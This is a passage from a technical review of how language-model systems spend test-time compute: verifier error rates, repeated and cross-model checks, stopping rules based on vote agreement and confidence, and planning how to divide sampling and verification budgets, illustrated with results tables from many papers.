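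They also found that filtering mathematics solutions with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B added 10 points or less on the easiest and hardest problems, where the stronger verifier had little advantage. There was little to correct on the easiest problems, and neither verifier was good enough on the hardest. In the table above, the gain is also smaller at both extremes, even though the verifier's error rates are constant, and is largest when about a third of the samples are correct.

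So a gate should ideally send a verifier tasks of medium difficulty, but average confidence may not identify them, as the AIME chip problem showed.

### Does it help to check again?

Running an unreliable check several times and taking the majority verdict works when the errors are random. For example, if a verifier accepts each correct answer 60% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the majority of many checks will accept nearly all of the correct answers.

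Repeating a check can also amplify a verifier's mistakes. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and each check has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them. It has a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. A single check therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many checks accepts all of the persuasive ones and none of the rest, so the false-accept rate rises to 60%. Suppose the verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so that repeating the check doesn't change how many correct answers it accepts. If 40% of samples are correct, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) then falls from 56% with a single check to 50% with the majority vote.

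The general condition compares two ratios. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of one check, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k checks. Repeating the check lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. A higher false-accept rate alone isn't enough, because the true-accept rate may rise even more.

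Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Each check used a verdict from one of eight language-model judges, picked at random. The table compares one check with the majority verdict of nine checks.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which nine checks lowered or raised the ceiling | lowered on 61% | raised on 86% |
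| Average ceiling, one check → nine | 71.8% → 71.7% | 56.9% → 63.8% |

On the MATH-500 problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges are different models, so these errors are shared across models. Nine checks changed the system's actual accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so they wasted compute but did almost no harm. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine checks raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

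Lee and colleagues' web agent shows similar limits. On Online-Mind2Web, its success rate was 27.4% with one arbiter call per step, 30.7% with a majority vote of ten, and 29.3% with a majority vote of twenty. On WebArena-Lite, it was 44.6% with ten calls and 42.0% with twenty. The single gated call did better than any of these and used less than half as many tokens as ten ungated calls.

### Asking the same model

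An extra check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. Asking the same model again takes the fewest resources but adds the least new information. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether this second call is worth making. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model then checked its own answer, which gave the P(True) score described earlier.

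Phalod compared this self-check with a score that needs no second call. This score adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and converts the totals into probabilities. The figures are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: self-check | ARC-Challenge: token probabilities | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
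| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The self-check was better for three models on the science questions and for none on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when asked again, which would explain the difference, but the two question sets also differ in other ways. TinyLlama's self-check was worse than guessing on TruthfulQA, so a gate that used it would have been more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

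The comparison isn't exact because the self-check rated the option with the highest average token probability, while the other score was for the option with the highest total, and these sometimes differ. For a gate, the error rate among accepted answers matters more than the AUROC. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the 80% of science questions with the highest confidence scores, its error rate was 27.1% using the self-check and 23.5% using token probabilities. When it answered only the top 50%, the error rates were 12.1% and 14.8%, respectively.

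CATTS also uses the same model for its extra check, and the check seems to help. This may be because the arbiter's task differs from that of the original call. The arbiter receives several proposals together and can compare them, which a model judging a single answer can't do.

### Asking a different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the solver's answers overall, the same gain as in the table for the verifier ceiling. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by a model of the same family, and most from checks by one of another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

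Training for reasoning made self-checking less useful and checking answers from other model families more useful. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they write. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate self-check then largely repeats work the model has already done. This fits the evidence on self-consistent errors, where adding a detector based on a second model caught mistakes that the first model's own signals missed.

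Checking with a different model helps little if the solver is much stronger than the verifier. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models wrote coherent solutions that built on an early mistake. If 30% of samples are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, rejecting 68% of the wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers to 57%. Rejecting 17% raises it only to 34%, which barely justifies the extra call.

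How much checking helps also depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on recalling facts. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, but a model that doesn't know a fact can't easily verify a claim about it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that active checking lowered accuracy by 4.17 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, because it changed right answers to wrong ones. A vote among five samples raised accuracy by 1.88 points but used about five times the tokens.

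Replacing the checker with another model gave mixed results for coding agents in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026). At one gate threshold, the system solved 73.3% of tasks when a MiniMax model chose among the candidates and 72.0% when its own verifier chose. At another threshold, with an untrained version of the verifier, it solved 70.1% with MiniMax and 72.0% with its own verifier, which also cost less. These differences are too small to show which checker is better, so a builder would have to test both on the tasks the gate selects.

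### Training a model on the reverse task

Training can add information even when the verifier starts as a copy of the solver. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B to produce the reasoning that connects a given question and answer. Korman trained it on the solver's own attempts to assign a higher probability to reasoning that led to a right answer than to reasoning that led to a wrong one.

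To check a new sample, the reverse model reads the question and the proposed answer and computes how probable the solver's reasoning is, averaged over its tokens. Computing this score takes one pass and requires no answer key. The system then submits the sample with the highest score.

Korman tested this with 32 samples per problem on GSM8K and on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. The results include only problems with at least one right and one wrong sample, because the choice of sample makes no difference on the other problems.

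| Problems | Number | Reverse model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The Countdown result is impressive, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Submitting the sample with the shortest reasoning also reached 86.9% on Countdown, so a crude rule achieves about half of the improvement over voting. Countdown also doesn't need a learned verifier, since a program can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

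The GSM8K results are more relevant to a gate. Overall, the reverse model's accuracy was within noise of voting's, but it was twice as accurate as voting where most samples were wrong and 7 points less accurate where most were right. A gate that kept the vote when agreement was high and used the reverse model otherwise might combine the advantages of both. Korman didn't test this, and the gate would sometimes choose the wrong method because samples can agree on a wrong answer.

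### Running tests

Tests provide information that a language model doesn't have, because they run the program and compare its output with a known result. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, even if it looks right, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests don't cover the case it gets wrong.

Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass the original tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a much larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs. This false-accept rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false-accept rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. The result replicates earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely than a weak model's to fail only on rare inputs.

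A fixed set of tests therefore becomes a worse verifier as the model improves. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 31% of wrong ones. If 5% of the sampled programs for a problem are correct, only about 15% of those that pass would be correct. The remedy is to write more tests, especially for unusual inputs, and to measure the false-accept rate again whenever the model changes.

Reward models, which are trained to score answers, have a similar problem that is easier to fix. Iyengar tested 19 of them on answers from two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. When he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. Much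 of the apparent increase in false acceptances came from the larger model's answers scoring higher in general.

### Asking a person

A person can supply information missing from both the model and the tests, such as what the user meant by an unclear request. None of the experiments in this section measured how often people accept right and wrong answers on the tasks a gate selects for extra checking, so we can't use them to compare people with models and tests.

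The ceiling also applies to human reviewers. If only 5% of the sampled answers to a task are correct, a careful reviewer who accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will still be wrong about half of the answers they approve. A reviewer who relies on the model's explanation may do worse, because coherent reasoning can make a wrong answer persuasive. On the hardest tasks, asking reviewers to solve the problem without seeing the model's answer may work better than asking them to approve it.

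## How should a gate divide a limited compute budget?

A gate should use its next sample or check on the task where it will add most to the expected number of right answers. This is often not the hardest task, because extra work is wasted on a problem the model can't solve, just as it is on one it always solves.

### Expected gain and difficulty

If each sample is right with probability p, coverage after N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so one more sample raises it by

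p(1 − p)^N

This is the chance that the first N samples all fail and the next one succeeds. It is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), which is about 0.11 after eight samples and 0.03 after 32.

| Share of samples correct (p) | Gain from one more sample after 8 | Gain from one more sample after 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | almost 0 |
| 0.11 | 4.3 points | 0.3 points |
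| 0.03 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.01 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |

Suppose a system has 24 samples to divide among three tasks, with p values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.001. The table compares an equal split, a split that favours the hardest task, and one that always gives the next sample to the task with the largest gain.

| Samples for each task | Expected number of tasks with a correct sample |
|---|---|
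| 8, 8, 8 | 1.84 |
| 1, 1, 22 | 1.12 |
| 3, 21, 0 | 1.99 |

Favouring the hardest task is much worse than ignoring difficulty altogether. The best split gives that task nothing.

Higher coverage helps only if the system can recognise the correct sample. With the imperfect verifier from the previous section, which accepts correct answers with probability t and any given sample with probability s, Iyengar's formula implies that one more sample after N adds tp(1 − s)^N to accuracy. If t is 0.9 and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the gain at p = 0.11 after eight samples is 0.7 points, compared with a 4.3-point gain in coverage. The gain is smaller because the verifier has already accepted at least one answer 93% of the time, and that answer is often wrong. If the system chooses by vote instead, another sample can lower accuracy by making a common wrong answer more likely to win.

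The value of p isn't available to a gate, and average entropy didn't separate the AIME chip problem from the problems with no correct samples. Spending the budget on the highest-entropy tasks first would therefore waste some of it on tasks where the gain is close to zero. A gate should also compare gains per unit of compute, since samples on hard problems tend to be longer.

### When does a gate save compute?

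The gate uses compute too. If one sample is one unit of compute, a gate that draws G samples per task and flags a share q of the tasks for a check that uses K units will use G + qK units per task on average. Drawing one sample and checking every task uses 1 + K.

| Policy | Check costs 20 | Check costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, check every task | 21 | 6 |
| Eight samples, check 20% of tasks | 12 | 9 |
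| One sample with a confidence score, check 20% of tasks | 5 | 2 |

With eight samples, the gate saves compute when the check is expensive but not when it costs only five samples. In general, it is cheaper than checking everything when

K > (G − 1)/(1 − q)

which is 8.75 samples in this example. A gate that needs only one sample is always cheaper than checking everything, and so is any gate in a system that would draw the eight samples for a vote anyway.

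This comparison ignores differences in accuracy. A vote among eight samples may produce a better initial answer than a single sample, and checking every task can correct errors that the gate would accept. Suppose the gate accepts 80% of answers and 5% of those are wrong. If a check corrects 60% of wrong answers, checking the accepted answers too would fix 2.4% of all tasks. But if the check also spoils 5% of right answers, it would ruin 3.8% of all tasks, so the extra checks would use more compute and lower accuracy. If it spoiled only 1%, they would raise accuracy by about 1.6 points.

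Giannone and colleagues list the number of samples needed to estimate difficulty as a limitation of their method. Their gate uses 32, so if it flags 20% of tasks, by this formula it saves compute only when the check uses more than about 39 samples' worth. The procedure they propose for flagged problems, described below, develops only 16 solutions at once. Running it on every problem would probably take about half as much generation as the gate alone, although it might not suit the easy problems. A smaller gate or a probe on the model's activations would greatly reduce the compute needed for routing.

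### Stopping when samples agree

A system can reduce the compute the gate uses by drawing samples one or a few at a time and stopping when it has enough evidence. DeepConf's early stopping also cuts off individual samples before they finish.

The simplest rule stops sampling when all the answers in a window of, say, four samples match. Adaptive Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers only the vote counts of the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. It computes the probability that the leader would stay ahead under further sampling, using a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1, and stops when this probability reaches 95%. Four votes to none are enough, since the probability is then 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If the second answer has one vote, the leader needs six.

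*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) uses a similar rule that also reserves some probability for answers the model hasn't given yet. With GPT-OSS-20B on 500 MATH problems, taking an average of three samples matched the accuracy of always taking ten, and an average of about ten matched always taking 100. Token use fell proportionally less than the number of samples, because the rule stops earliest on easy problems, where each sample is short.

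Stopping early also makes a gate worthwhile for checks that use less compute. Suppose the eight-sample gate stops after four samples on 70% of tasks because all four agree. It then draws an average of 5.2 samples per task instead of 8, and it saves compute if the check uses more than 5.25 samples' worth, down from 8.75. The tasks whose samples disagree are natural candidates for the verifier.

### Stopping on confidence

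Confidence scores can shorten sampling further if they add information that the vote counts lack. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the probability that the sample is right.

1. Draw a sample and compute its confidence score C, for example from the average probability of its tokens.
2. For every possible answer, multiply together C for each sample that gave that answer and (1 − C)/(K − 1) for each sample that gave another one.
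3. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Stop if the highest result reaches a threshold or the system has drawn 16 samples. Otherwise, draw another.

Suppose a question has four options, and the first sample answers A with a confidence of 0.8, giving A a probability of 0.80. If the second sample also answers A, with a confidence of 0.7, A's probability rises to 0.97 and sampling stops because it exceeds the threshold of 0.95. If the second sample answers B with the same confidence, A's probability falls to 0.57 and sampling continues.

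The calculation treats the two samples as independent evidence about the right answer, so a model that makes the same mistake twice looks 97% certain. Aghazadeh and colleagues also analyse noisy scores, and their result implies that if scores are generally above chance level and don't depend on which answer a sample gives, the method eventually settles on the most common answer, as a vote does. It can pick a less common right answer only if the samples that give that answer tend to score higher.

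On five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, with two 7-billion-parameter models, the method used an average of 4.9 samples instead of 16. Its accuracy was 73.55%, compared with 73.61% for a vote among all 16. But for each set, Aghazadeh and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the method matched the vote's accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. With the highest threshold they considered, the method used 7.7 samples and was 73.62% accurate. The agreement rule with a window of four used 9.0 samples and was 73.59% accurate. Confidence therefore probably saves some samples beyond what agreement saves, but far fewer than the 11.1 saved relative to the 16-sample vote. Most of the difference in sample use between the two thresholds comes from graduate-level science questions, where the method used 2.1 samples with the threshold chosen for that set and 10.5 with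 the highest.

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method that keeps the Beta rule but gives confident samples more votes.

1. Draw one sample and measure its confidence over its least confident stretches, as in one version of DeepConf. If the score is above a threshold, accept the answer immediately.
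2. Otherwise, keep sampling. A sample whose score is z standard deviations above average counts as e^(0.7z) votes, with a minimum of one. Stop when the Beta rule gives the leading answer a 95% chance of staying ahead, or after 16 samples.

A sample one standard deviation above average counts as about two votes, so two such samples with the same answer are enough to stop, whereas the ordinary rule requires four. Every sample counts as at least one vote, so low confidence never counts against an answer.

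The method can set the first threshold from 128 labelled questions. Without labels, it fits two bell curves to the scores of all questions in the batch and treats the curve with the higher scores as the correct answers. The table shows the version without labels for Gemma-3-4B. Omni-Math contains olympiad-level problems. The savings are in computation, compared with a vote among 16 samples.

| Problems | Accuracy, vote of 16 | Accuracy, reliability-aware | Saved by a window of four | Saved by vote counts | Saved by reliability-aware stopping |
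|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.0% | 60% | 62% | 69% |
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 71.4% | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.5% | 29.9% | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| Omni-Math | 29.9% | 30.5% | 24% | 27% | 31% |

Counting votes accounts for most of the saving. Using confidence as well reduces the remaining compute by another 6% to 22%. Across five models, the saving was smaller on Omni-Math (22% to 40%) than on GSM8K (59% to 79%) because samples on hard problems rarely agree early. These rules save compute mainly on easy tasks and still use a lot on hard ones, whether or not the extra samples help.

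Accepting an answer after one sample worked well for strong models on easy questions. Gemma-3-27B settled 41% of GSM8K questions this way and was right on 99.4% of them. The small Llama-3.2-3B settled 18% of the MATH problems after one sample but was right on only 88% of those, and its overall accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.4%. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may fail for systematically overconfident models, because the extra votes would go to wrong answers and stop the sampling before other answers could appear.

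### What does a certified vote guarantee?

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. The rule keeps two running scores, both starting at 1. The first compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the second compares it with the remaining answers combined. In a simple version, each vote for the leader multiplies both scores by 1.5, a vote for the runner-up halves the first, and a vote for any other answer halves the second. For a 10% risk of error, sampling stops when both scores reach 10. Six votes in a row for an established leader are enough, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

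With this method, the system can check the scores after every sample without weakening the guarantee. Repeated checks would weaken the guarantee of an ordinary significance test, because each one adds another chance of a false positive.

The rule guarantees only that the winner is probably the answer the model gives most often, not that it is likely to be right. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the rule certifies that answer as quickly as the right answer to an easy question.

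The number of samples needed is roughly

2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's true shares for its two most common answers and ε is the accepted risk. With a risk of 10%, shares of 80% and 10% require about 8 samples, while shares of 40% and 30% require about 320. A system that insists on certification can therefore spend most of its budget on close contests, including contests between two wrong answers.

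In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems, the rule used an average of 75 of 100 possible samples. Accuracy was 62.2%, the same as with all 100. But a vote among ten samples was 61.6% accurate, so about 65 more samples per problem gained 0.6 points. Certification is useful when someone needs to know the model's most common answer. To raise accuracy, it would probably be better to use that compute for a verifier or a different model.

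Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also trained the models further to make their answers agree more. With a limit of 100 samples, this raised the vote's accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 62.2% to 85.6% and reduced the average number of samples from 75 to 67. The training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so it can also make a wrong answer easier to certify.

### Extra generation on hard problems

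If few samples are correct, changing how the model generates them may help more than drawing additional ones. Giannone and colleagues use entropy to redirect sampling while the reasoning is still in progress:

1. Start 16 solutions to the same problem.
2. Extend each one by 128 tokens and measure the entropy of its recent tokens.
3. At about a fifth of the steps, redraw the set of solutions at random, favouring those with low entropy. Some partial solutions are copied and others disappear.
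4. Continue for up to 120 steps.

They tested this on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from each of three years, with the same small Qwen model as before. The baseline was 16 independent samples.

| Problems | One sample: independent → resampled | Majority vote: independent → resampled | Lowest entropy: independent → resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.0% → 22.8% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
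| AIME 2025 | 4.9% → 8.3% | 10.7% → 10.7% | 7.1% → 17.9% |
| AIME 2026 | 5.6% → 14.7% | 3.6% → 17.9% | 10.7% → 14.3% |

The accuracy of a single sample rose by 6.1 points on average. Final-answer accuracy rose by about 7 points with a vote and about 5 with entropy selection, but the gains varied from year to year. A quarter of an AIME set is seven or eight problems, so a change on one problem can move these figures a lot. Even with resampling, the vote was wrong on about four in five of the problems.

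Resampled solutions aren't independent, because several can share the same beginning. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ordinary samples, so a gate shouldn't apply the same threshold to both. Favouring low entropy can also eliminate a correct but high-entropy line of reasoning, like the one correct sample on the chip problem.

Giannone and colleagues propose using their entropy gate to send hard problems to this procedure, but their main experiments test the two separately, and they leave routing in real use to future work. On AIME 2026, the gate flagged an average of 4.2 of the 30 problems, all of them hard. If a vote on those problems gained the same 14.3 points as on the hardest quarter, a rough estimate is that accuracy over the whole set would rise by about 2 points. The gate has already drawn 32 samples per problem, so resampling the flagged ones would add only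 about 7% more generation. However, the vote helped most on AIME 2026, and the same calculation for AIME 2025 gives no gain.

The third method adds hints from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. With eight guided solutions per problem, the accuracy of a single sample rose from 50.1% to 62.5% on AIME 2026 and from 28.2% to 37.1% on HMMT 2026. The baseline uses 32 solutions, but comparing the two counts leaves out the computation needed to write the hints. The larger model has almost seven times as many parameters, so each token it writes takes roughly seven times as much computation. A builder should also test whether having the larger model answer the flagged problems itself works better than having it write hints.

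### Planning from a labelled pilot

A builder can use a small set of tasks with known answers to measure where compute helps. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, does this in four steps.

1. Draw a pilot of samples, typically 32 per task, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how far different models fail on the same tasks.
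3. Use these estimates to predict the success rate of every available plan within the budget. A plan specifies which models to use, how many samples to draw, and how many verifier calls to make or how strict the verifier should be.
4. Apply the plan with the highest prediction to new tasks.

Iyengar fitted the planner on half of each task set and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

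| Tasks and verifier | Planner | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Strongest model: 12.35; equal mix of models: 16.73 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | Strongest model: 0.94; most accurate model for its cost: 3.74 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | One judge call per sample: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge call per sample: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
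| SWE-bench Verified, language-model verifier | 0.33 | Fixed threshold: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

Across all the tests, the planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one test. The largest gaps exaggerate the planner's advantage. On MATH, the rule that always uses the strongest model gives no answer when the budget is too small for one sample from it, and any sensible builder would switch to a smaller model.

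The planner also needs an accurate model of the verifier. Its SWE-bench result comes from a version that accounts for the verifier being more lenient on some issues than others. A version that assumed the same error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold did. When the planner chose between the two versions automatically, it lost 0.56 points.

On SWE-bench, the right amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. The planner therefore used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. A gate that sends a task to a verifier should usually send several candidates with it, or leave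 enough budget to generate more.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from dividing samples between two of them. The success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models should have added 5 points. It actually added 1.6, while the planner had predicted 2.4.

The planner chooses one plan for a whole set of tasks, so it doesn't replace a gate that reacts to each task. Iyengar also tested a simple way of moving compute between tasks on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The system stopped working on a problem once a program passed the public tests and gave the unused samples to unsolved problems. This raised the success rate by an average of about 0.4 percentage points over the fixed plan, with the same total compute. With a budget of 64 units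 per problem, the rate rose from 11.0% to 11.7%. The gain was small because no model could solve most of the problems, so the extra samples often went to tasks where p was close to zero.

A pilot also uses compute. On CodeContests, 32 samples for each of 70 problems means drawing 2,240 samples per model, and the builder needs to know which are correct. This is easy to justify for a service that handles many similar tasks, but not for a single small batch. The builder also has to repeat the pilot when the model changes.

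### Dividing verifier calls

When verifier calls use most of the compute, the system has to decide which answers to check and how thoroughly. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides one shared budget among 100 GSM8K questions, each with a single answer from Qwen3-8B. The verifier that uses the least compute checks only whether the output contains a readable final answer. The next one has Qwen3-8B solve the question again and compares the results. The one that uses the most compute does this five times and takes a majority.

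The method certifies an answer when it is confident that all three verifiers would accept it more than half the time. It favours the answers that look cheapest to certify. For a verifier that costs c per call, the estimated cost is proportional to

2c/(acceptance rate − 0.5)²

so an answer with an acceptance rate of 0.6 costs 16 times as much to certify as one with a rate of 0.9. The method therefore certifies easy and medium questions before it spends heavily on hard ones, and it certified more answers than an equal division of the budget.

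This order makes sense if the goal is to approve as many answers as possible. It is a poor way to correct mistakes, because many of the answers that take the least compute to certify were already right. Xue and colleagues also point out that a certified answer isn't necessarily correct. Both substantial verifiers use the model that wrote the answer, so they will tend to approve any mistake the model makes consistently.

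*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) divides verifier calls among the steps of a single solution. At each step, Llama 3.2 1B proposes several next moves. A program discards moves that it can't parse or that contradict what is already known, and a small trained scorer ranks the rest. The verifier checks only the highest-ranked moves, and the number it checks depends on how widely their scores are spread.

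| Method on 500 MATH problems | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed move | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Discard invalid moves first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank moves and check a fixed number | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions | 64.0 | 51.8% |

Reducing the number of calls from 64 to 44.8 saves 30%, as Qu reports in the main results, not the 44% given in the abstract. The accuracy gain over beam search is 3.4 points, about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The saving in calls is more convincing, although the call count leaves out the scorer's computation.

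It is also unclear why varying the number of checks helps. The rule checks more moves when their scores are widely spread, on the assumption that a wide spread means uncertainty. But if lower scores are better, scores of 1, 5, 5 and 5 have a wide spread and an obvious winner, while 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 have a narrow spread and are almost tied. The rule would check more moves in the first case. The gap between the two best scores would show more directly how close the decision is, as the margin does for votes.
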